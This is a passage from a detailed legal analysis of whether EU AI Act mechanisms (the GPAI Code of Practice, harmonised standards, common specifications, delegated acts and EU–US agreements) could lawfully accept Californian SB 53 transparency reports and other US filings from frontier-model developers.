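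The main limit is that a code must cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Under Article 56(2), the AI Office and the Board need only "aim to ensure" this coverage, but under Article 56(6) the Commission must assess whether the code achieves it. If a revised Code accepted any transparency report that complies with SB 53 as a complete Model Report, a signatory could follow the Code without assessing manipulation or justifying its decision to release the model. The Code would then no longer cover the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission could not properly find it adequate.

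The drafters have more freedom over details that the Act does not fix. For example, Article 55 doesn't mention the Code's requirements for five random samples from each evaluation or a new Model Report every six months. A revised Code could accept a US report without the samples, as long as the AI Office could ask for them later. It would be hard to justify limiting that concession to companies with American filings.

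A clause that described acceptable documents by their contents, without naming SB 53, would also be safer if American law changed. The drafters could adapt a mechanism already in the Code. When signatories identify risks, they must take into account information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose (the Code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes). The AI Office could similarly keep a list of suitable foreign reports and remove any whose contents changed.

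### Whether a revision is worth the trouble

A lawful revision would add little to what signatories can already do. If the US document must contain everything the Code requires for an item, the company could already submit it as an annex. If the document may contain less, the revision could leave a gap in the Code's coverage. The main benefit would be that every signatory would know in advance which pages the AI Office will accept.

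The certainty of a published rule has some value because all signatories could use the rule, unlike the outcome of a confidential dialogue. A rule might also influence American practice. If California knew that the AI Office would accept its incident form with three more items, the state might consider adding them. If it did, developers would have one fewer form to complete.

There is also a diplomatic argument for a clause that accepts American documents. *From Code to Compliance*, a paper by the think tank interface, argues that the Code's success depends partly on how it is updated and on how the AI Office manages its relationship with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That centre's mission includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The clause would be an easy gesture of goodwill towards the centre, but it might not impress anyone in Washington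 if it left every European duty in place.

The objections are stronger at the moment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to enforce the Code fully. They worry that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. A clause that accepted more self-written reports would not address this worry, and could make it worse if officials assumed that someone had already checked a Californian filing.

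Reopening the text might also leave the companies that want the change with more paperwork, when they had hoped to save a few days of it. The current wording took four rounds of feedback to settle. If drafting began again, civil society groups could ask for stricter reporting in response to this year's incidents, and some providers could ask for weaker security measures.

A revision would also not directly help Meta, which has not signed the Code. Meta could cite the new clause as evidence of what the Commission considers good enough when arguing for its own alternative means of compliance, but the Commission would still assess that case separately.

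Guidance could achieve most of the same benefits more easily. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, and the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance on the Act. A table matching parts of a Californian transparency report to items in the Model Report would not change anyone's duties. The AI Office could prepare one with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs to make application of the Code more consistent.

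The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) similarly interprets another part of the Code, the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risks. It uses the wording, context and purpose of the existing text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. A US developer could use the checklist to find out whether the governance section of its Californian framework is complete.

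### When the Code might change

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which means by the summer of 2027. The European Commission says that new technology, changes in risks, or experience applying the Act may also prompt formal updates. The incidents of 2026 could easily count as a reason to start early. The AI Office may propose a streamlined process for updates, but the Commission does not explain in its published answers how that would work.

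No formal revision of the Code appears to be under way in early December 2026. Uuk's summaries of the November meetings of the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum mention enforcement, recent technical developments and several other subjects, but not a revision. The Board expects to meet next in early March.

The first Code took almost a year from the AI Office's call for participants to publication. If a full revision began in mid-2027 and took as long, a clause on foreign reports would arrive in mid-2028, around the time of the first Illinois audits. A signatory that releases a model before then would have to rely on the annexes, references and links that the current text allows.

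## Harmonised standards built on international ones

A technical standard could serve both regimes without either government recognising the other's law. If ISO and the IEC, two global standards bodies, published a standard for reporting model evaluations, a developer could commit to it in its Californian framework, and the EU could give the same text legal effect under Article 40 of the AI Act. Following the standard would then create a presumption of conformity, which is stronger than anything the Code offers. But no such standard exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission does not appear to have asked for one.

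### From a request to a presumption

*Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to start the process by requesting standards. It must do so "without undue delay" for all the requirements on high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the duties in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V (Articles 53 to 55). The words "as applicable" seem to let the Commission decide when models need a standard, so a developer would struggle to argue that a request is overdue.

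The requests for AI standards go to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. They draft through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials observe and explain the law but don't write the text. An American company can send experts through a European subsidiary, but it can't vote on the result, because a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation law reserves the main decisions on requested standards for the national bodies.

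The European Commission then assesses the finished standard. It told the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce its tests. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

The last criterion could be a problem for frontier AI, because much of the Code concerns the company, such as how skilled its testers are, how much time they get, and who is responsible for each risk. But the Commission can't be applying it very strictly, since the first AI Act standard it approved is about how companies manage quality.

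If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption arises only after that, and only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duty in question. An annex to each standard matches its clauses with the articles of the law. JTC 21's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), already has one.

If the annex to a standard on model security listed only Article 55(1)(d), a developer that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with just the cybersecurity duty. A developer may also follow part of a standard and be presumed to comply with the duties that part covers. The presumption can't cover the duty to give notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, because that duty is in Section 1 of Chapter V, which Article 40 doesn't mention.

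The presumption can also end after a standard is published in the Official Journal. If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to the standard, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

### How an international text becomes a European one

Article 40(3) requires participants in standardisation to take into account existing international standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". This gives American material only a small opening, because the drafters only have to consider the international text, and "interests" is broad enough to justify rejecting almost anything.

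The procedures for developing international and European standards together are older than the Act. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can agree that one of them will lead a project, and then both memberships vote on the draft at the same time. The IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. According to the European Commission, European standards can cite international ones or adopt them in full, and European standards bodies prefer to use international texts where they fit the law.

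Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC in which the United States has a vote. A method that American companies developed to comply with a Californian statute could become an international standard through SC 42, although the statute itself could not. The US delegation would propose the method, other countries would amend it, and JTC 21 could then consider the resulting standard.

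Adoption as a European standard is still not enough for a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI activities, appears as "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001" in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a product page from the British standards body. The letters EN indicate that it is also a European standard. Yet the Commission ruled that it could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

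The main problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define "risk" differently. The standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to the company's own goals, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A maker of recruitment software could follow the standard carefully and still worry more about losing a large customer than about unfairly rejecting applicants.

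JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. For companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001, BSI offers a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations. These companies save some work, but their existing system does not give them a presumption of conformity.

That is only one case, and it concerned a long and specific article. Article 55 might be easier to match with an international text. It requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which strongly suggests a role for standards, and it doesn't specify what those protocols should contain. But the disagreement about risk could return if an international standard adopted California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

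### The standards clause in SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, the first of which is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's law includes the same topic.

The clause doesn't name any standards or set a minimum. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at three standards and found one of them useful. California also doesn't presume that a developer that follows a standard has met its other duties.

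Still, the clause can give a standard some force, because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework to report every evaluation according to an ISO standard, but skips the section on failed tests. In the EU, it would lose the presumption for that section but could try to prove compliance another way. In California, it might have broken the law, so a cautious company would promise to follow only the parts of the standard it was sure it could meet.

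International standards could also influence the scope of SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and it must consider similar thresholds in international standards. If an international standard used 10^25 operations, the department could recommend that California do the same. If the legislature then changed the law, more companies would have a US report to reuse.

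### Where the work stands

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in June 2025. According to its title, the 2025 request covers only high-risk AI systems. Its ten areas include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern systems or the companies that provide them, and none concerns the duties on models in Chapter V.

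According to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission chose to test the Code before starting on standards for models. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission intends to work with standards bodies on documentation, evaluation and risk management. These are the right subjects for a shared standard, but announcing this intention does not start the Article 40 process.

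Waiting to write a standard makes some sense. If the Code's requirement for five random samples from each evaluation turns out to be useless, the drafters can revise a voluntary code more easily than a standard that gives companies legal protection. The drawback is that, for now, no model provider can get a presumption of conformity.

JTC 21 is also working on standards for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard published in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert records that the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. Other standards are late. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would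 be available by the end of 2026. The draft standard on logging went out for comment this year.

Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. Parts of it might help a frontier developer protect a model, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity under Article 55, because CEN and CENELEC drafted it in response to the request on high-risk systems.

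Several international documents could contribute to a future standard for models.

| Document | Subject | Possible use for a frontier developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing an organisation's AI activities | Responsibilities and internal reviews | The Commission has already rejected it for Article 17 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk management | The structure of a risk assessment | It gives guidance, so there is little to conform to |
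| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | Protecting model weights | It doesn't specify which attackers a developer must resist |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Competence of testing laboratories | Choosing outside evaluators | It is about laboratories in general, not AI |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing AI systems | Planning and recording tests | Its focus is AI systems, not the dangerous capabilities of frontier models |

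A developer can cite any of these in a Californian framework today. In Europe, each would be evidence at most.

In July 2026, the European Union added a paragraph to Article 40 that requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act's high-risk rules and EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. Lawmakers therefore accept that one standard can reduce duplicate work. But the new paragraph covers only EU laws and doesn't extend to Chapter V.

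The Commission has evaluated Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's standardisation law, and announced a revision in its 2025 single market strategy. If the revision speeds up procedures, it would help this route more than most, since this route depends on two sets of committees. For now, Article 40 relies on the 2012 regulation.

### A shared standard for evaluation reports

Take the company from the earlier worked example. Suppose SC 42 publishes a standard for reporting model evaluations. It would require a report to identify the exact model version, state whether its safeguards were on, describe the tools and time testers had, explain the scoring, and give full results with margins of error and sample outputs. It wouldn't specify which dangers to test for.

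The Commission requests a European standard, and JTC 21 compares the international text with the Act and finds a clause that lets companies leave out results for commercial reasons. This suits a public report in California, but the Commission needs the full results to supervise a model. JTC 21 adopts the text without that clause and adds an annex linking the standard to the documentation of evaluations under Article 55(1)(a) and Annex XI. The Commission approves the European version and publishes its reference.

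The company now writes one full report following the European version of the standard and gives it to the AI Office. Its Californian framework mentions the standard, and its transparency report summarises the results and links to a public copy with sensitive details removed.

| What the Commission might ask | What the standard settles |
|---|---|
| Did the company record its biology tests properly? | The law presumes so, unless the Commission shows otherwise |
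| Were the biology tests difficult enough? | Nothing, because the standard covers only reporting |
| Did the company test for manipulation? | Nothing |
| Were the remaining risks low enough for a release? | Nothing |
| Could the company send only its public Californian report? | Only if that report meets every requirement of the European version |

The presumption would make a real difference in the first row. If an official thought the scoring method needed more explanation, the company could point to the clause that governs explanations, and the Commission would have to show why following it was not enough. But the Commission could still test the model itself under Article 92. A well-documented test that missed a danger would not protect the company.

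SC 42 could write a more ambitious standard that also covers the tests. It might require testers to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, or to give it the tools a skilled attacker would have. The presumption would then extend to the second row. But methods for testing frontier models change quickly, so a standard that names particular tests could be out of date before the Commission cites it. A general instruction to use good tests would last longer, but would probably fail the Commission's criterion against arbitrary choices. Reporting is easier to standardise because the contents of a good report change more slowly than the tests.

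### What the courts have decided about standards

Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law once the Commission has published their references. The court established this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth centre on crushed stone it had bought from a supplier. The Irish Supreme Court asked how to interpret the European standard for such stone, and the Court of Justice ruled that it had the power to answer.

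The Court of Justice and a Californian court could therefore each interpret the same words, and neither would have to follow the other. If a shared standard required "representative" sample outputs, the Court of Justice would decide what that meant for the presumption of conformity in Europe, but a Californian court might read the word differently when enforcing a company's framework. To be safe, a company would have to satisfy the stricter reading.

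The Court also held that the presumption in the EU's construction law did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was fit for sale under ordinary contract law. By the same reasoning, a developer that followed a harmonised standard for the AI Act could still lose a private lawsuit over harm from its model.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned access to standards, which companies normally have to buy. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused in order to protect the copyright. The Court of Justice ruled for the non-profits, because people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law.

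Free access to harmonised standards helps anyone who wants to check what a frontier developer has to do, but it complicates the use of international text. ISO and the IEC earn money by selling their standards, and if the EU cites one, the Commission may have to release it for free. In late 2024, the two bodies sued the Commission over the release of standards that contained their material. They could become less willing to let CEN and CENELEC adopt their texts as harmonised standards, which would close the main route to a shared standard.

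The ruling doesn't make the drafting process public. The Commission's view is that it need not disclose drafts or the minutes of drafting meetings, because a draft is not part of EU law. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy and about the influence of large technology companies in JTC 21. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee's working groups, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia.

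The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision from 25 November, found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press for more openness. The complaint would probably be made again, and more forcefully, if JTC 21 were adopting a text that American developers had helped write for their own reports. Parliament could then use its right to object.

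### Where a shared standard stops

A developer would gain the presumption of conformity only if its reports followed the standard, even if it complied fully with SB 53. The route would remain available if Congress overrode the state laws, because the standard would still exist. Mistral could use it on the same terms as OpenAI, and so could companies that no state law covers, including those whose models fall between the American and European thresholds.

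Time is a bigger problem, because nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the publication of the first reference to one. At that pace, a request in January 2027 for a standard covering models would produce a usable one in mid-2030. A finished international standard could shorten the European stage, but it would have to be written first. The 2026 amendment lists late standards among the reasons companies found the Act harder to comply with than lawmakers had expected.

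Some duties would stay outside any international standard, above all the copyright policy and the training-content summary. A standard could still cover technical parts of the copyright duty. For example, the Code already requires signatories' web crawlers to follow robots.txt, a widely used file format in which site owners list the pages crawlers should not visit. But the company would still need a European policy explaining how it uses such tools.

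A narrow standard might also affect companies that rely on the Code. Articles 53 and 55 let them do so only "until a harmonised standard is published", and do not address standards that cover only one duty. The sensible reading is that the Code would remain available for the other duties. Otherwise, a standard on evaluation reports alone would leave signatories with nothing to rely on for incidents or copyright. For evaluation reports, a signatory might have to switch to the standard or show compliance in another way.

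Following the standard would remain optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, so no developer would have to rewrite its Californian reports. A request could matter even if CEN and CENELEC refused it or failed to complete it, because that is one of the conditions for the Commission to write common specifications itself.

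## What the Commission can do by its own legal acts

The Commission can adopt some binding rules for model providers itself, without a new law. It has no power to declare US law equivalent to the AI Act. At most, it could adopt a rule letting providers use US documents to supply information the Act already requires, but the two powers best suited to that are unavailable in December 2026.

| Provision | What it provides for | Position in December 2026 |
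|---|---|---|
| Article 56(6), old version | An implementing act giving a code of practice "general validity" | No longer exists |
| Article 56(9) | An implementing act with common rules for Articles 53 and 55 | Either lapsed or unavailable while the Code is adequate |
| Article 41 | An implementing act with common specifications | Unavailable until a request for a standard on models fails |
| Article 53(5) | A delegated act on measuring training compute and energy use | Available |
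| Article 53(6) | A delegated act amending Annexes XI and XII | Available, but only to reflect changes in technology |
| Article 53(1)(d) | The AI Office's template for training-content summaries | In use, and open to revision |

The Commission must submit drafts of the implementing acts in the table to a committee of member-state representatives. If a qualified majority votes against a draft, the Commission can't adopt it unless an appeal committee takes a different view. The European Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but can't veto it.

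### The deleted power to approve a code

The original Article 56(6), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act never defined "general validity". It might have meant only that any provider in any member state could rely on the approved code, or that the code became the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

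The difference would have mattered a lot to Meta. Under the modest meaning, Meta could have used a clause accepting foreign documents without signing the Code, if the Code had contained one. Under the stronger meaning, Meta would have lost its right to argue from its own documents. Either way, the Code would have had to cover Articles 53 and 55, so approval could not have made a Californian report enough for full compliance. US developers therefore lost less from the deletion than they might think, and those that have not signed the Code may even have gained some security.

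The European Commission itself proposed giving up this power in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It called the package of amendments containing the deletion "technical in nature" and prepared no separate impact assessment for it. According to recital 41 of the final amendment, binding approval of codes is not strictly necessary because their legal effect is limited.

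Lawmakers applied the same reasoning to a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission can no longer impose one by implementing act and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Having just given up binding acts on these subjects, the Commission would need a good reason to adopt one for American filings.

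The Commission had already found codes adequate without using the approval power. On 8 and 9 July 2026, before the power's deletion took effect, the Commission and the AI Board found another code, on labelling AI-generated content, to be adequate. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), companies can rely on that code across the EU, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission had treated the 2025 Code for models the same way.

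Recital 41 makes clear that an adequacy assessment of the Code is now enough for signatories such as OpenAI to benefit from it. However, the amendment left the phrase "approved code of practice" in Article 53(4), and the text of Article 55(2) on euaiact.com has it too. Read literally, the phrase would deprive signatories of that benefit, because nobody can approve a code any more.

The Commission also could not use the leftover phrase to approve SB 53 as if it were a code, because the phrase describes the consequences of an approval without authorising anyone to grant one.

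### Whether Article 56(9) is still alive

Under Article 56(9), the Commission may also adopt common rules for Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office assesses a code and finds it inadequate. These rules would bind every provider, including Meta. But the Code was ready in July 2025 and the Commission found it adequate, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this power still exists.

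The argument that the power has lapsed starts from its purpose. Lawmakers wanted a fallback in case Chapter V began to apply without a usable code, which did not happen. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* supports this view because it ties both conditions to "the time this Regulation becomes applicable". An adequate code existed both when Chapter V began to apply in August 2025 and on the Act's general application date in August 2026.

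The argument that the power can revive relies on the article's grammar. The date applies to finalising a code, while the clause about an inadequate code starts with a new "or if" and has no date. The Commission must also keep evaluating codes after its first assessment. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's favourable finding left the 2025 Code subject to future monitoring, evaluation and potential adaptation. If the Commission later decided that the Code no longer dealt properly with loss of control, it would be odd for the Act to give it no quick way to fill the gap.

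The 2026 amendment supports both sides. Lawmakers kept Article 56(9) when they deleted the approval power in Article 56(6), which suggests that they thought Article 56(9) still had a use. But they also rewrote Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, to let the Commission adopt common rules whenever it finds such a code inadequate, and they did not remove the date from Article 56(9) to match. That omission may not have been deliberate, because they also left in the expired deadline of 2 May 2025 for finishing codes.

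The argument for revival seems slightly stronger because recitals, unlike articles, are not binding. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. However, courts do use recitals to interpret ambiguous wording, and the wording here is ambiguous enough that a court could decide either way.

Even if the power can become available again, it is poorly suited to recognising US reports. The Commission would first have to find the Code inadequate, which would threaten the legal certainty that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories gained by signing. If it made that finding mainly to let US reports count, a court could annul the resulting rules as a misuse of powers. A genuine finding of inadequacy is more likely to follow a serious incident, and the Commission would then probably want more information from companies.

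Common rules adopted in those circumstances could still include a clause letting companies submit foreign documents, such as Californian test results, that contain what the rules require. Providers that follow common rules get no presumption of conformity under the Act, although the Commission would find it hard to fine them for doing so.

### Common specifications under Article 41

Common specifications do come with a presumption of conformity, but the European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out demanding conditions. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and that request must have failed in one of four ways:

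- None of the European standards bodies accepted it.
- They missed the deadline.
- The standard did not sufficiently address fundamental rights.
- The standard did not comply with the request.

Article 41 also requires that the Official Journal contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the same duties, and that the Commission not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. The Commission does not appear to have requested any standard for models, so it can't use Article 41 for them yet.

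The Commission could take this route soonest if CEN, CENELEC and their telecoms counterpart ETSI all refused its request for standards, since the EU's standardisation law gives them one month to say whether they accept. If one of them accepted and then ran late, the Commission would have to wait for the deadline to pass, which could take years. It could hardly send an impossible request in the hope of a refusal, because a recital of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution".

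Once the conditions are met, the Commission must inform the committee that oversees EU standardisation and consult the Act's advisory forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia. The member states then vote on the draft. The Commission would still have fewer people to persuade than with an international standard, and it would control the text.

The Commission could include a clause on foreign documents in the specification. It might list everything an evaluation record must contain and accept any document that contains all of it. As with a harmonised standard, the presumption of conformity would extend only to the duties the specification covers.

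Common specifications are also limited by definition to technical specifications that provide a means of complying with the Act. A list of what a test report must contain fits that definition, but a statement that California's legislation regulates the subject well enough does not, because it contains no technical requirement.

The presumption might also be short-lived, because when the Commission publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, it must repeal the parts of its specification that cover the same duties. A member state that thinks a specification is inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission must consider whether to amend the specification.

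Under Article 41(5), a model provider that does not follow the common specifications must "duly justify" that its technical solutions comply with the Act "to a level at least equivalent thereto". A US developer can therefore argue that its technical solutions are equivalent, but not that the US law it followed is.

Suppose a specification required testers to fine-tune a model to remove its refusals before testing its knowledge of biological weapons, but a US company instead gave its outside laboratory an early version that had not been trained to refuse. The company could use the laboratory's report to argue that this method revealed the model's abilities at least as well. The strength of that argument would depend on the quality of the test, not on whether the company had also summarised the results for California.

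Common specifications could even make compliance harder for a company that relies on American documents. Today it must show that its alternative means are "adequate", a term open to debate. With a specification in force, it would probably have to match a benchmark the Commission had written.

The consequences for companies that follow the Code are less clear. Article 53(4) lets them rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is published, but the article doesn't mention common specifications. A signatory could probably offer its adherence to the Code as the justification that Article 41(5) requires, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

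### Changing the documentation annexes

Article 53(5) already allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on methods of measurement and calculation for model documentation, in particular for the computing power used in training and the model's energy consumption, which are both listed in Annex XI. According to the European Commission text, the aim is "comparable and verifiable documentation".

The Commission could use this power to bring the EU's method of counting training compute closer to California's, which includes the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. If the methods matched, a company's engineers could do one calculation for both. This would save work, but it wouldn't amount to recognising any US report, because SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to state the amount of compute.

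Article 53(6) goes further by letting the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". For instance, if models began to keep learning after release, the Commission could require documentation of how the developer tracks the changes. A new California statute is not a technological development, so Article 53(6) would not justify adding a clause that recognises it.

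The Commission might try to get around this by deleting items that Californian reports leave out. It could justify deleting an item that technological change had made meaningless, but not one that was still useful and merely inconvenient for US companies.

Delegated acts also face more political control than implementing acts. Under Article 97, either the Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them at any time, and either can block an individual act by objecting within three months of notification. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects. A delegated act that favoured American filings could therefore take effect only if neither institution objected, and both must also agree to any amendment of the Act.

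### Cross-references in the training-content template

The template for training-content summaries is the easiest of these instruments to change, because the AI Office provides it under Article 53(1)(d) without a committee vote or an objection period. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

EU lawmakers already require the template for fundamental rights assessments to leave room for cross-references. They gave no such instruction for training-content summaries, but Article 53 doesn't forbid cross-references there. The AI Office could let a provider fill in a field in the summary by linking to another public document with the same information.

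California's training-data law, AB 2013, would supply the most useful material. It requires developers to publish, among other things, whether they bought or licensed their data and when they collected it. A provider could link to those disclosures where the European template requires the same facts. The template also requires a list of the web domains from which the provider took the most text. The provider couldn't rely on a link for that list, because AB 2013 doesn't require developers to publish one.

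Frontier safety reports would contribute much less because they contain very little about training content. A company also could not answer a question in a public summary by citing a confidential filing with Cal OES. The AI Office has to ensure that the summary remains "sufficiently detailed", so it could not accept a vague American document just because it covered the same subject.

Links would make these summaries harder to use. A photographer in Lisbon who wants to know whether a developer copied her website would have to compare two documents, one of them written for American readers. The link might also stop working if California repealed its law and the company took down the page. The AI Office could reasonably decide that companies should copy the information into the template, which would take them a few minutes.

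The Model Documentation Form looks similar, but it belongs to the Code. Adding a field for foreign documents there would mean revising the Code.

### What the EU treaties allow

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) limits these powers further. Lawmakers may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power they delegate.

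The Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (2012). The Council had used an implementing power to adopt rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, including when they could stop ships and where they should take people rescued at sea. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices between conflicting interests, which only the legislature could make.

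Replacing the European duties with a Californian law would very likely involve the same kind of choice, namely whether Europeans should go without an assessment of manipulation, or of cyberattacks that cause less than $1 billion in damage, to spare companies some work. Officials could advise on that choice, but Parliament and the Council would have to make it.

Lawmakers can sometimes delegate decisions about equivalence, however. In recital 45 of the 2026 amendment, they treated the Commission's new power to limit duties that overlap with EU product law as a power over non-essential elements. They wrote that power for a specific purpose, with conditions to protect people's health, safety and rights, and the Commission can't use it for foreign laws on AI models.

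The Commission's powers also depend on the exact wording of the delegation. *Parliament v Commission* (2016) concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, an EU fund for transport, energy and telecoms networks. The law allowed the Commission to "detail" funding priorities, which it did by adding a new part to the law's annex. The Court annulled this because a power to fill in detail does not include a power to amend the law's text. Article 53(5) of the AI Act also uses the verb "detail", so the Commission would have to put its measurement methods in a separate act. It could amend the annexes only under Article 53(6).

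Under Article 291 TFEU, the Commission adopts implementing acts where a law needs uniform conditions for its application. The Court set out the limits of these acts in another *Parliament v Commission* (2014), about EURES, a network of public employment services. An implementing act may give further detail on a law's content if it respects the law's essential general aims and is necessary or appropriate for applying the law. But it may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements.

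The Commission won the EURES case because it had only described in more detail how the network should operate. It could rely on that ruling to defend a rule about which documents companies may use, as long as the rule did not change the underlying duty.

### A lawful clause and an unlawful one

Suppose the conditions in Article 41 have been met and the Commission is drafting common specifications for evaluation records. It could lawfully include this sentence:

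> A provider may supply any item listed in this specification by submitting a document prepared under the law of a third country, if the document is up to date, contains all the information required for that item and has no redactions.

It could not lawfully include this one:

> A provider that has published a transparency report under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act shall be deemed to have fulfilled its obligations under Article 55(1).

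The clause on third-country documents changes only where the information can come from. The company from the earlier worked example could submit its complete biology results in their existing format, but it would still have to test for manipulation and record the results. An official could check each item against the specification without forming a view of Californian law.

The clause on Californian reports would change the company's obligations. The company could skip the manipulation tests and would not have to report a serious incident in Europe, because Article 55(1) contains that duty too. The Commission would in effect have amended the Act by implementing act, which the EURES ruling forbids. A softer clause saying that the company "shall be presumed" to comply would have the same problem, because Article 41 grants a presumption to models that conform to a technical specification, not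 to companies that have filed a report elsewhere.

Some clauses would be harder to classify. The Commission might accept California's incident form as a first report under Article 55 if the company sent it within two days and added the names of any other companies affected. Accepting the form seems lawful, because Article 55 requires "relevant information" without prescribing a form. If the Commission also let companies report only the incidents that California covers, it would narrow the reporting duty itself.

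An unlawful clause might survive for a while, since the Commission's acts remain valid until a court annuls them or the Commission withdraws them. But the Parliament has sued before, in the cases on sea borders, employment services and infrastructure funding, and it would have an extra reason to sue over an implementing act that it could not veto. An annulment normally applies from the date the act was adopted, although the Court can preserve some of the act's effects. A US developer that had relied on the clause to release several models could then find that Article 55 had applied in full to all of them.

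## International agreements between the EU and the United States

The Commission can't rewrite Article 55 on its own, but a treaty between the EU and the United States could change what the article requires of American companies. The AI Act itself provides for a much narrower kind of agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, a testing organisation in a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states authorise to check products against EU law before sale. The foreign organisation must meet the requirements for European ones, such as independence and competence, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

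### Article 39 and the Illinois audits

Suppose an American company makes a face recognition system that needs a notified body's certificate. Under a suitable agreement between the EU and the United States, a laboratory in Texas could examine the system and issue the certificate. The laboratory would still apply the EU's rules, because Article 39 allows a foreign assessor but doesn't change the requirements.

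The text on the European Commission's *Recital 127* page encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements, under which each side accepts the results of the other's assessment bodies. It doesn't mention safety frameworks or model reports.

Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, and Chapter V has no comparable certification step for models. A model's provider assesses the risks itself under the Commission's supervision, so a foreign body has no certificate to issue. A Californian framework is also the company's own account of its work, so the EU would have no independent assessor to recognise.

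From 2028, Illinois will require audits by outside assessors, but these won't bring developers' reports under Article 39, because Chapter V still won't require a certificate. If an agreement allowed it, an auditing firm could separately seek authorisation to certify high-risk systems, but this wouldn't change the status of its model audits under the Act.

The audits might matter more in a future negotiation, because governments accept each other's independent assessors more readily than companies' descriptions of themselves. For instance, a treaty could let the firm that audits a developer in Illinois also carry out the independent evaluations that the Code requires, but the firm would have to test the model itself to the Code's standard.

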